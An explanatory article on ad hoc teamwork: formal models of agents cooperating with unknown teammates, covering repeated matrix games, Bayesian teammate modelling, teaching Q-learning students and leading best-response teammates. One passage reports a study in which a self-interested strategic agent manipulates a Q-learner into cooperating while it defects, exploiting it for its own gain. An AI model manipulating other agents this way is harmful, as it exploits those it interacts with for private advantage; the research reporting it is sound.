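# Ad hoc teamwork: formal models of cooperating with unknown teammates, from repeated matrix games to open teams

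## What is ad hoc teamwork, and what must a model of it specify?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has not trained with and cannot coordinate with in advance. An agent is any robot or program that chooses its own actions. The problem belongs to multi-agent systems, a field of artificial intelligence. Most of its formal tools come from game theory and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

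Rescue robots are the usual example of ad hoc teamwork. After an earthquake, robots from many developers arrive at one site to find survivors in places too dangerous for human crews. The robots share this goal, but their developers never met, they may lack a common communication protocol, and nobody knew beforehand which robots would be there. The designer of one robot cannot reprogram the others. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) opens with this case and adds one from commerce, in which a new program has to work alongside an old trading program that a firm depends on but can hardly modify.

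### The 2010 challenge

A year later, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to create an autonomous agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute.

They also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents, given a domain of tasks and a pool of possible teammates. The tester draws a task at random, then draws from the pool a team that can already do the task to some minimum standard. The tester removes one member at random and records the team's score with each candidate in that member's place. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

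The test uses team scores to rank individual agents. The ranking holds only for the domain and the pool of teammates that the tester chose, so an agent that does well among fast robots may do badly among slow ones. The candidates know the pool but not which of its members they will meet. Since the pool may be infinite, they can know very little about their teammates, for example only that none moves faster than two metres per second. According to the slides of Stone's 2010 talk *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, the comparison is most meaningful when the two candidates have similar individual skill. Otherwise a stronger robot could win without being a better partner.

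Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem to three assumptions:

- There is no prior coordination. Nobody can assign roles or train the team together before the task begins.
- The ad hoc agent, meaning the one the designer controls, has no control over its teammates. It may influence what they do, but it cannot change the rules by which they decide.
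- The teammates are collaborative. Some may have goals of their own, like a soccer forward whose contract pays extra for goals, as long as these do not conflict with the common objective.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the same three, so the definition has been fairly stable. Many formal models make the last point stricter by giving every member the same reward, called a common payoff.

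Most research on teams avoids the problem of unknown teammates by preparing the whole team in advance. Human players practise together, and robot soccer teams rely on what Stone calls a "locker room agreement", conventions that their designers fix before the match. The modern equivalent is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains all the agents jointly. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires control of every agent during training. Mirsky and colleagues also report that jointly trained agents often work well with each other but poorly with new partners. A small payoff table shows how this can happen and why methods for beating opponents do not solve the problem.

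### The basic tools, in one payoff table

In 2013 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, used this table, which had already appeared in the 2009 paper:

| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc agent plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ad hoc agent plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Ad hoc agent plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

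The ad hoc agent picks a row of the payoff table and its teammate picks a column at the same time. This pair of choices is a joint action. Each cell holds one number because both agents receive the same payoff. In a repeated matrix game, the agents play the same table many times, and nothing else in the world changes.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other agents are expected to do. The best response is a0, for a payoff of 25, if the teammate is sure to play b0, and a2, for a payoff of 40, if the teammate is sure to play b2. Usually the designer can at most hope to know the teammate's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the teammate plays b0 with probability p and b2 otherwise. On average, a0 earns 25p, a2 earns 40(1 − p), and a1 earns 10 whatever p is. The best response is a0 when p is above about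 0.62 and a2 when p is below that.

Two joint actions in the table are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. They are (a0, b0), worth 25, and (a2, b2), worth 40. A pair that trains together could settle on either. If an agent from a pair that settled on the first teams up with one from a pair that settled on the second, they play (a0, b2) or (a2, b0), both worth 0, even though each agent was competent with its own partner.

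Treating the stranger as an opponent does not help either. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes sense to choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result. In this table, the single action with the best guarantee is a1, which always yields at least 10. Randomising between rows can raise the guarantee to at most about 15.4, because no row averages more than that against a hostile partner who plays b0 with probability 0.62 and b2 otherwise. An agent that plays this way gives up more than half of the 40 available to guard against hostility that does not exist in a team. Its problem is that it does not know its partner's habits.

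Bayes' rule is the standard way to acquire that information from observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses about the teammate are equally likely at the start. A "habitual" teammate plays b0 with probability 0.9 and b2 with probability 0.1, while an "ambitious" one plays b0 with probability 0.2 and b2 with probability 0.8. Before any play, the chance of b0 is 0.55, and the best response is a2, with an expected payoff of 18 against 13.75 for a0. If the teammate then plays b0 once, the posterior for "habitual" rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the chance of another b0 rises to 0.77. The best response switches to a0, with an expected payoff of 19.3 against 9.1 for a2. One observation is enough here only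 because the teammate's true policy is assumed to be one of the two hypotheses.

This calculation treats the teammate's policy as fixed. Many teammates react to what they see, so an action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one. A Markov decision process models such problems as one decision maker acting in a changing world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The aim is to maximise the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

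A teammate can be modelled as part of such a process if its behaviour depends only on something the ad hoc agent can track. For example, if a teammate always plays the best response to the ad hoc agent's previous action, the state is that action. With γ = 0.9 and a0 as the previous action, playing a0 for ever gives a total discounted reward of 25 / (1 − 0.9) = 250. Playing a2 for ever gives 0 on the first step, because the teammate still plays b0, and 40 on every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 360. So a2 is much better over time than repeating a0, the best response to b0, even though a2 is the worst choice for the current step. The total of 360 is the action value of a2 in that state, which is the expected discounted reward from taking the action and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

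Computing action values this way requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning estimates them from experience instead. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), write the update as

q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) · q_old(s, a) + α · (R + γ · V(s′))

where s is the state, a the action, R the reward received, s′ the state that follows, and V(s′) the highest current estimate for any action in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.1 and all estimates at zero, a first reward of 25 moves the estimate to 2.5. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy in a Markov decision process whose state the learner can observe in full, provided it keeps trying every action and lowers α suitably over time. A teammate that is itself learning can break the first of these conditions, because the same action in the same apparent state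 then has different results from one week to the next. In this literature Q-learning serves both as a method for the ad hoc agent and as a model of the teammate.

### Four things a model must specify

The 2010 challenge is too broad to solve as stated, and Stone and colleagues expected early work to restrict the teammates, the team and the task. A formal model sets these restrictions by specifying which agents the designer controls, what is known about the teammates' policies, what the environment is like, and whether membership can change. The basic model in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) makes four assumptions, each of which can be relaxed: the designer controls one agent, every teammate plays the best response to the actions it last observed, the environment is a repeated matrix game, and no agent joins or leaves.

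The designer usually controls only one agent, and Mirsky and colleagues make this part of their definition. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead studies N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which a team has a group of controlled agents and a group of uncontrolled ones. The controlled agents must then work with each other as well as with unknown teammates.

The most contested question is how much the ad hoc agent knows about its teammates' policies. In the challenge, teammates are "previously unknown", yet several of the best-understood models assume that the agent fully knows its teammate's behaviour. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) objects that ad hoc teamwork reduces to a planning problem if the agent knows both the task and its teammates' behaviour. Stone and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection in the 2013 article. They argued that the behaviour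 of each make of rescue robot may be public knowledge even when nobody knows in advance which combination will arrive, and that an old robot on Mars cannot be changed however well its designers understand it. Both the objection and the reply seem right, because planning around a partner that cannot be changed is part of the problem but does not cover teammates whose behaviour is unknown. In intermediate cases, the agent knows that the teammate follows one of several listed policies, or knows the teammate's learning rule but not its current state.

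Whether the agent knows how its teammate behaves is also separate from whether the teammate adapts. The best-response teammate in the example above adapts at every step, yet the agent can predict it perfectly. If a teammate instead always plays the same mixed strategy and the agent doesn't know the probabilities, the agent has to learn them even though the teammate never adapts.

The description of the environment covers the states, if there are any, the order of moves, and what each agent can see. A repeated matrix game has no state apart from the history of play, so it isolates coordination. A model of a rescue site needs states to represent walls, batteries and survivors in changing positions. The Bayesian update above worked because the ad hoc agent saw its teammate play b0. But in *Making Friends in the Dark*, the agent sees only part of the environment and none of its teammates' actions,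 so it must infer those actions from their effects.

Researchers were late to relax the assumption that a team's membership is fixed. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that much of the work on ad hoc teamwork keeps the number and kind of teammates constant within a single run. A team whose size or membership can change is called an open team, but papers differ on when the change happens. In the 2024 model of Wang and colleagues, the set of agents present can change from one step to the next, so an agent may lose a teammate just after learning how it behaves. In *Shapley Machine*, the team is redrawn at the start of each episode (a complete run of the task).

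### A line of descent drawn afterwards

The earliest model that fits this description comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz, who never used the term ad hoc teamwork. They wrote about "controllable" and "uncontrollable" agents, and in half of their paper a controlled teacher tries to steer a student that learns from rewards. The 2009 paper on best-response teammates does not cite them, but the 2010 challenge names their work as the closest in perspective, apart from a study by Stone and Kraus, and the 2013 article repeats the comparison. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for cooperation between language-model agents, instead credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing the problem in 2005.

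The missing citation in the 2009 paper suggests but does not prove that Stone and colleagues reached the problem independently. The resemblance is also partial, because the 1996 student cares only about its own payoff and mostly plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. But the 1996 paper already has a designer who controls one agent and cannot change the other.

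## Can one agent teach a teammate that learns from rewards?

Control theorists distinguish events that a controller can trigger or block from events that it cannot. Brafman and Tennenholtz applied this distinction to agents. In their "partially controlled multi-agent system", the designer chooses how the controllable agents behave and can influence the uncontrollable agents only through what the controllable ones do. What the designer can achieve depends on how the uncontrollable agents make decisions. The 1996 paper studies both rational agents, which know the game and maximise their expected payoff, and agents that learn from rewards.

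### Threatening rational agents

In the first study, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a warehouse where robots from several designers share tools. A "social law" requires every robot to put its tools back. This works until a new designer builds a robot that saves time by leaving tools lying around. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that some of the original designer's robots punish offenders. The punishment is hard-wired and everyone knows about it in advance, so a rational newcomer obeys the law and the punishers never have to act.

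The number of punishers needed depends on the payoffs. In their example, two agents drawn at random from the population play a prisoner's dilemma in each round. Both get 2 if they cooperate and −5 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and its partner gets −10. The law is to cooperate. A lawbreaker gains 8 against an agent that follows the law (10 instead of 2) and loses 7 against a punisher that defects (−5 instead of 2). With p punishing and c conforming agents, breaking the law lowers an agent's expected payoff if 7p > 8c. The ratio p/c must therefore exceed 8/7, which means that more than 53% of the agents a lawbreaker might meet must be punishers. A designer who controls most of a system can use this approach, but it doesn't help one who controls a single robot.

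Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that the harshest punishment, the one that holds the offender's payoff as low as possible, is the punisher's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game where the punisher's payoff is the negative of the offender's. The required ratio also depends on the choice of law. If mutual cooperation is worth 0 instead of 2, it ties for the highest total payoff with the two outcomes in which exactly one agent defects. Their general condition then gives a required ratio of 2 for a law of mutual cooperation, but only 1/2 for a law that tells one player to defect and the other to cooperate, because a lawbreaker has less to gain under the second law.

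### Which games leave something to teach

The second study has one teacher, which the designer controls, and one student. The teacher knows the payoff table and sees both agents' actions. The student doesn't know the table and learns only from the payoffs it receives. The two cannot communicate, so the teacher can influence the student only through its own actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this embedded teaching. For example, a robot that knows the area could guide a newcomer by blocking its path whenever it goes the wrong way.

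Each agent has two actions, and the teacher wants the student to learn action 1. The student's payoffs are:

| | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Student plays 1** | a | b |
| **Student plays 2** | c | d |

The difficulty of teaching depends on the order of these four numbers:

| Teaching is | Condition | Example (a, b, c, d) | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | a > c and b > d | 6, 5, 1, 2 | The student learns action 1 anyway; always playing I makes the advantage clearer |
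| Easy | Only one of a > c and b > d holds | 5, 1, 2, 6 | Always play the action that makes action 1 pay more, here I |
| Hopeless | c and d both exceed a and b | 3, −2, 5, 6 | Nothing |
| Hard | c > a > d > b | 5, −10, 10, −5 | No single fixed action works |

Apart from ties, every other game becomes the hard case if we swap the names of the teacher's two actions. In the hard case, the student has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma player, with action 1 as cooperation and action 2 as defection. Defection gives the student a higher payoff in that round whatever the teacher does, but the student gets more from mutual cooperation (5) than from mutual defection (−5). A teacher can use this if it cooperates mainly when the student cooperates and defects mainly when the student defects. In the hopeless case, even perfect matching would fail, because the student's worst payoff from action 2 is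 better than its best payoff from action 1.

### The teacher's Markov decision process

To find the best way to teach, Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the student as the changing world in a Markov decision process. They make three assumptions:

- The student's next internal state depends only on its current state s and on the two actions just played, the student's aₛ and the teacher's aₜ. Write this as s′ = τ(s, aₛ, aₜ).
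- The student chooses action aₛ with a probability ρ(s, aₛ) that depends only on its current state.
- The teacher knows that state. It can work it out if it knows the student's starting state and learning rule and sees every round.

The teacher places a value u on each student action. In the prisoner's dilemma, u is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The teacher maximises the expected sum of these values, with a discount factor γ₀ that makes early successes count slightly more. In the resulting decision process, the states are the student's internal states, the actions are the teacher's, and

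P(s, s′, aₜ) = the sum of ρ(s, aₛ) over all student actions aₛ for which τ(s, aₛ, aₜ) = s′

U(s) = the sum of ρ(s, aₛ) · u(aₛ) over all student actions aₛ

where P is the probability of moving from s to s′ and U is the teacher's expected reward in state s. Earlier rounds can affect the student's future only through its current state, so a teacher that knows this state gains nothing by also remembering the history. The optimal policy for the decision process is therefore the best of all teaching policies, including those that use the whole history.

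The optimal value is also an upper bound for every teacher, because a teacher that cannot see the student's state can do no better than one that can. Brafman and Tennenholtz regard this bound as a property of the learning algorithm that measures how much any agent can influence such a student. It also depends on the game and on the student's starting state.

We can work out part of one round by hand for the simplest student in the experiments. This student keeps one value q for each action and updates it by the Q-learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future rewards. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/T). The temperature T sets how random the choice is, and when T is high, the two actions are almost equally likely. The payoffs (a, b, c, d) are 10, −13, 13 and −6.

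Suppose both values are 0 and T is 1, so the student is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the teacher cooperates, the student either earns 10 for cooperating, which raises its chance of cooperating next time to 0.73, or earns 13 for defecting, which lowers that chance to 0.21. The average is 0.47. If the teacher defects, the chance becomes 0.21 if the student cooperated and 0.65 if it defected, for an average of 0.43. Cooperating is therefore slightly better for the next round. But a teacher that could always match the student's move would reach 0.73 or 0.65, an average of 0.69, so most of the difficulty is in predicting the student's next move.

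### A student without memory

Brafman and Tennenholtz call this simplest student a blind Q-learner, because it sees neither the teacher's actions nor its own past. Its state is two numbers. The researchers divided the possible values into about 40,000 states and computed an approximately optimal policy, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. They then averaged the results over 100 runs of up to 10,000 rounds.

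At temperatures of 1 or below, this policy brought the student's cooperation close to 100%. There was a sharp change at around 2.5, and at higher temperatures even the approximately optimal teacher had limited influence. The payoffs explain why. A perfectly taught student, which values cooperation at 10 and defection at −6, would almost never defect at a temperature of 1, but would defect in about one round out of six at a temperature of 10. Each time the teacher failed to predict a defection and cooperated, the student would earn 13 for defecting.

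A second blind Q-learner in the teacher's place did worse at every temperature. The two learners reached about 80% cooperation at low temperatures but never settled on consistent mutual cooperation.

The optimal policy requires a model of the student, so Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous move, in effect guessing that the student will repeat it. It worked badly, and a single lapse shows how it can go wrong. Suppose the same well-taught student, which values cooperation at 10 and defection at −6, defects once by chance while the teacher is cooperating. It receives 13, so the value of defection rises from −6 to −4.1. In the next round the student will probably cooperate again, just as the teacher punishes it for defecting. It receives −13, and the value of cooperation falls from 10 to 7.7. Both changes make defection more attractive.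 The punishment comes one round late, and a student without memory attributes it to its current move.

A variant of tit-for-tat defects only after two defections in a row. It did better than the original, and at some temperatures better than the second learner, but Brafman and Tennenholtz still found both methods disappointing.

### A student with memory

The other student is a full Q-learner whose state is the last joint action. It has four states and keeps a value for each of its two actions in each state. It also takes future rewards into account, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

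The extra structure creates too many states for Brafman and Tennenholtz to compute an optimal policy. A grid of 40,000 states allows about 200 levels for each of two values, but eight values at the same resolution require about 10¹⁸ states. Their theorem still guarantees that an upper bound exists for this student, but they had no way to calculate it.

Tit-for-tat, which had failed with the simpler student, now worked very well. Cooperation increased with the temperature and reached almost 100% above a temperature of 3. The student can earn only −13 or −6 in the round after it defects, because the teacher then defects, but it earns 10 or 13 in the round after it cooperates. Because the student remembers the last joint action and looks ahead, it can learn that defection leads to a bad state. Tit-for-tat also makes the student's problem easy to learn, because the teacher's next move depends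 only on the last joint action and the student therefore faces a fully observable Markov decision process.

This success depends on exploration. At very low temperatures, a second Q-learner was a better teacher than tit-for-tat. The same was true when the temperature started at 75 and fell in each round to 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.05. On that schedule, the temperature drops below 1 in about 50 rounds and then settles near 0.5, so the student has little time to discover the consequences of its actions. Longer memories also made teaching less effective, because the student had to learn values for many histories that didn't affect the teacher's actions.

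Michael Littman and Peter Stone found a similar contrast between the two kinds of student. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001) studied learners that play a best response, assuming that their own behaviour does not affect the other player. Slides on this research from AT&T Labs-Research include a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. Tit-for-tat earned 1.4 against a Q-learner without memory and 2.9 against one with memory.

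### Predicting when tit-for-tat will work

Brafman and Tennenholtz derived a formula to predict when tit-for-tat will succeed with a Q-learner. Let p be the probability that the student cooperates, and assume that p changes slowly. The teacher copies the student's last move, so it also cooperates with probability p. If the student cooperates now, it expects to earn p·a + (1 − p)·b. The teacher will then cooperate in the next round, in which the student expects p·a + (1 − p)·c. Ignoring everything after that round, cooperation is worth

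p·a + (1 − p)·b + γ[p·a + (1 − p)·c]

and by the same reasoning defection is worth

p·c + (1 − p)·d + γ[p·b + (1 − p)·d].

At the start the student is equally likely to do either, so p is 0.5. Doubling the difference between the two expressions gives

DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − [c + d + γ(b + d)].

Tit-for-tat should work if DIF is positive. With payoffs of 10, −13, 13 and −6 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the terms for cooperation come to −3 + 20.7 = 17.7 and those for defection to 7 − 17.1 = −10.1, so DIF is 27.8. The blind Q-learner ignores future rewards, which is the same as having γ = 0, and DIF is then −3 − 7 = −10. The formula therefore agrees with the results for both students. No prisoner's dilemma has a positive DIF at γ = 0, because DIF is then (a − c) + (b − d), and both differences are negative by definition.

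Brafman and Tennenholtz tested the formula on a number of payoff tables and discount factors, using the falling temperature. When DIF was below 0, the student's cooperation rate was almost always below 20%. When DIF was above 8, it was usually above 65%. Between 0 and 8, the formula was not a useful guide. For the payoffs above, DIF equals 42γ − 10, so this range covers discount factors from about 0.24 to 0.43. Solving the student's problem exactly gives a threshold inside that range, at 7/23, or about 0.30. Only when γ is above this threshold is it best for the student to cooperate with tit-for-tat in every state, even just after a lapse. Looking one round ahead is a rough approximation, but it gives about the right answer here.

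### What the teacher has to know

The optimal teacher must know the payoffs, the learning rule, and the student's starting values. Later research on influencing learners often makes similar assumptions. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, built much the same decision process without citing the 1996 paper. Their "strategic" agent runs a copy of the learner's update rule to track the learner's current values, then plans how to change them. They extend the model to two strategic agents that compete over the same learner. They also prove a bound on the error from dividing continuous values into a grid, which the 1996 paper did not attempt. But the bound includes a factor that comes to 12,500 at their experimental settings, so it is too loose to guarantee much there.

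Planning over learners' values also appears in traffic problems. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes a system that recommends routes to a group of Q-learners. The paper defines the best recommendations as the optimal policy of a Markov decision process whose states include every learner's value table, and it uses a heuristic algorithm to steer the learners.

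*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two other methods that need less information about the learner. LOLA, from 2018, uses an explicit model of the opponent to train an agent to account for how its actions will change the opponent's next policy update. M-FOS, from 2022, learns to shape the opponent's learning without such a model. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) extended tit-for-tat beyond small payoff tables to more complex games, using deep reinforcement learning, which relies on large neural networks. Their agents begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and are willing to forgive.

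Knowledge of the student's payoffs is harder to do without. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that do about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done. Earlier studies, which all assumed that the agent knows the learner's payoffs, showed that it can steer such a learner and earn nearly as much as if it could announce its strategy first and have the learner respond. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs must first infer them from the learner's behaviour. This problem is smaller in a team with a common payoff, because an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its teammate's.

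### Is teaching a form of teamwork?

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Brafman and Tennenholtz with pioneering research on ad hoc teamwork. The student's self-interest alone makes that description debatable, and in most of their 1996 paper the teacher has no team objective either. The teacher's objective counts the student's good actions and ignores any losses incurred in bringing them about.

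In the prisoner's dilemma this does little harm, because mutual cooperation also gives the highest total payoff. But experiments by Arslantas and colleagues show that the same planning method can help or hurt the learner, depending on the teacher's goal. Two simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated 95% of the time. When a strategic agent that cared only about its own payoff replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because this agent induced the learner to cooperate while it defected. Its own payoff roughly doubled, from 0.104 to 0.205. In a game with three players whose interests were aligned, a strategic agent raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240.

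Brafman and Tennenholtz include one problem in which the teacher's own actions count towards the result. Two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each can push hard or gently. More hard pushes move the block further, but pushing hard is tiring. The payoffs are:

| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| **Student pushes hard** | 3 each | Student 2, teacher 6 |
| **Student pushes gently** | Student 6, teacher 2 | 1 each |

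A teacher that always pushes gently can easily get the student to push hard, because the student learns that pushing hard earns 2 instead of 1. But then at most 10,000 of the 20,000 pushes can be hard. A better teacher pushes gently for the first K rounds and then pushes hard. With a blind Q-learner that learns very slowly (a learning rate of 0.001) and a good choice of K, the number of hard pushes rose well above 10,000. Performance changed sharply near the best value of K. When both agents just learned from rewards, they produced only 7,618 hard pushes.

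The method probably works because the student is slow to notice that its rewards have changed. Once the teacher starts pushing hard, the student would earn 6 by pushing gently and only 3 by pushing hard. It keeps pushing hard because it learned earlier that gentle pushing brings low rewards, and it now seldom tries it. Switching too early leaves this lesson weak, while switching too late wastes rounds in which the teacher could have pushed hard.

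Even here the agents have no common payoff. Their joint aim is to move the block as far as possible, which takes two hard pushes, but their payoffs add up to 6 when both push hard and 8 when only one does. In their study of social laws, Brafman and Tennenholtz call a joint action efficient if it gives the highest total payoff. By that definition, the simple teacher, which always pushes gently, gets the more efficient result.

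In *To Teach or not to Teach?*, Stone and Kraus (2010) object that Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1996 teacher mostly gives up no payoff by teaching and so "in some sense" is not embedded in the environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a teacher embedded if it can influence the student only by acting in their shared world. Stone and Kraus also require the teacher's actions to affect the team's payoff.

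Their own model meets this requirement. An old robot collects cans from one of two beaches each day, always choosing the one with the better average so far. A new robot works while the old one recharges. It knows the true average for each beach and can also reach a third, better beach. The robots can see each other's results, and their goal is to collect as many cans as possible in total. This is a version of the k-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among k options with uncertain payoffs.

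Suppose the three beaches yield 10, 9 and 5 cans on average, and the old robot can reach only the last two. It has visited each of them once and, by bad luck, found 6 cans at the better one and 7 at the worse one. With one round left, it is about to choose the worse beach. If the new robot goes to the best beach, the team can expect 10 + 5 = 15 cans. If the new robot goes to the 9-can beach instead, it gives up one can on average. But if it brings back more than 8 cans, the old robot's average for that beach rises above 7, and the old robot goes there too, which adds four cans on average. Teaching is therefore the better choice when the chance of this is above one quarter. When the chance is above one half, the team can expect more than 16 cans.

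Stone and Kraus prove that the new robot should never visit the worst beach, and should never teach when the old robot is about to choose the better of its two beaches anyway. When payoffs are limited to separate values, such as whole numbers of cans, Stone and Kraus can compute the best policy exactly, in time that grows with the fifth power of the number of rounds. For normally distributed payoffs, they have an efficient exact method only for the last round. Teaching can be less worthwhile when more rounds remain, because the old robot may discover its mistake without help.

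In the 2013 article, Stone and colleagues write that teaching is considerably harder with random payoffs than in the 1996 model, where the same joint action always has the same result. The new robot may by chance collect only a few cans at the better beach, which would make the old robot's mistake worse.

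## How should an agent lead a teammate whose response it can predict?

In the bandit model, the old robot makes mistakes because it does not know the beaches. A teammate that knows every payoff can also hold a team back if it predicts its partner badly. In 2009, Stone and colleagues modelled such a teammate in a repeated matrix game with a common payoff. The teammate assumes that the ad hoc agent will keep acting as it has recently, and plays the best response. The ad hoc agent knows this rule, so it can choose each action partly for the response it will prompt, which Stone and colleagues call leading.

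Their 2013 article gives the example of an old rover on Mars that decides where to explore by watching where other robots go. A new rover knows of better areas but cannot message the old one, so it can only drive somewhere and let the old rover react.

Two numbers describe the teammate. Its memory length is the number of the ad hoc agent's past actions that it takes into account. Its random action rate, ε, is the probability that it picks an action at random instead of its best response. The main example uses the payoff table from the first section, which Stone and colleagues call M1. The last column gives the teammate's best response to each of the ad hoc agent's actions:

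| M1 | b0 | b1 | b2 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 | b0 |
| **a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 | b1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 | b2 |

Suppose the teammate remembers the ad hoc agent's last four actions, which were a1, a0, a1 and a1. The teammate then expects a0 with probability 0.25 and a1 with probability 0.75. Its best response is b1, which is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 30 = 22.75 on average, against 13.75 for b0 and 7.5 for b2.

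### Jump or detour

Suppose the teammate has a memory of one and never acts at random, and the agents have been playing (a0, b0) for a payoff of 25. They could earn 40 at (a2, b2), but b0 is the best response to a0, so the teammate will not switch to b2 first. It may not trust the ad hoc agent to play a2. A better-designed teammate might take the risk, but Stone and colleagues want an agent that adapts to its teammates "as they are, not as they should be".

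The ad hoc agent can jump straight to a2, or it can go through a1. Stone and colleagues compare paths by cost, which is the total amount by which the payoffs fall short of 40. (They do not discount future payoffs, so the payoffs themselves add up to infinity on either path.)

| Path | Starting step | Next step | Step after that | From then on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jump | (a0, b0), cost 15 | (a2, b0), cost 40 | (a2, b2), cost 0 | 0 | 55 |
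| Gradual path | (a0, b0), cost 15 | (a1, b0), cost 30 | (a2, b1), cost 7 | 0 | 52 |

The gradual path takes one step longer than the jump but loses less payoff. The jump earns nothing for one round because the teammate is still playing b0. On the gradual path, a1 earns 10 against b0 and brings the teammate to b1, against which a2 already earns 33.

Discounting does not change the ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing a2 for ever is worth 360, as calculated in the first section, while the gradual path is worth 10 + 0.9 × 33 + 0.81 × 400 = 363.7. The number of rounds left does change the ranking, and Stone and colleagues assume that enough remain. With two rounds left, staying at (a0, b0) is best, with a total of 50, compared with 43 for the gradual path and 40 for the jump. With three rounds left, the gradual path is best, with a total of 83, compared with 80 for the jump and 75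 for staying put.

### Finding the cheapest path

In a large table there are far too many paths to try one by one. Stone and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up from the solutions of smaller ones. Their method relies on the fact that a teammate with a memory of one responds to the ad hoc agent's last action and to nothing else. After a1, for example, the teammate plays b1 next whatever it is playing now. The algorithm therefore needs only one number for each of the ad hoc agent's actions, namely the lowest cost still to come after that action:

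C(i) = the minimum over k of [m* − M(k, BR(i)) + C(k)]

where i is the action just played, BR(i) is the teammate's best response to it, k is the ad hoc agent's next action, M is the payoff table and m* is its highest payoff.

In M1, C(a2) is 0, because the teammate answers a2 with b2 and the team can stay at (a2, b2). After a1 the teammate plays b1, and the ad hoc agent's best next action is a2, so C(a1) = 7 + 0 = 7. After a0 the teammate plays b0. The agent can then play a2, for a total of 40 + 0 = 40, or a1, for a total of 30 + 7 = 37, so C(a0) is 37. Adding 15 for the starting step gives the 52 in the table above.

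The algorithm finds the best paths of length 1 in its first pass, those of length 2 in its second, and so on. If the ad hoc agent has x actions and the teammate has y, each pass takes time proportional to d², where d is the larger of x and y. Stone and colleagues prove that the algorithm never needs more than min(x, y) passes, so the total time grows no faster than the cube of d, or O(d³).

The proof removes repeated actions from a path, whose length is the number of steps before the team settles at the best payoff. If a path were longer than x, the ad hoc agent would play some action twice. The teammate responds to that action in the same way both times, so the ad hoc agent could skip the steps in between and avoid the payoff lost on them. Similarly, if the teammate plays b1 at two steps, the ad hoc agent can do at the earlier step what it would have done at the later one, so an optimal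 path can be no longer than y either.

Some tables do require a path of the full length. In one such table with ten actions each, the last diagonal cell has a payoff of 100, the other diagonal cells 99, the cells just below the diagonal 98, and all the rest 0. The ad hoc agent has to lead its teammate down the diagonal one action at a time, which loses a total of 19 compared with a payoff of 100 every round. Skipping even one action means a round with a payoff of 0, and jumping directly from the first action to the last loses 101.

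Agmon and Stone later described the same task as finding the shortest path through a graph, which suggests a faster method. If each of the ad hoc agent's actions is one node, no edge has a negative weight, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find the path in time proportional to d².

### How often does a detour pay?

M1 could be a contrived example, so Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random tables of each size. They set the best cell to 100 and drew all other payoffs uniformly between 0 and 100. For each table they recorded the longest optimal path from any starting cell, with a teammate that has a memory of one:

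| Size of table | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 104 | 852 | 44 | – | – |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 662 | 316 | 19 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 72 | 636 | 263 | 29 |

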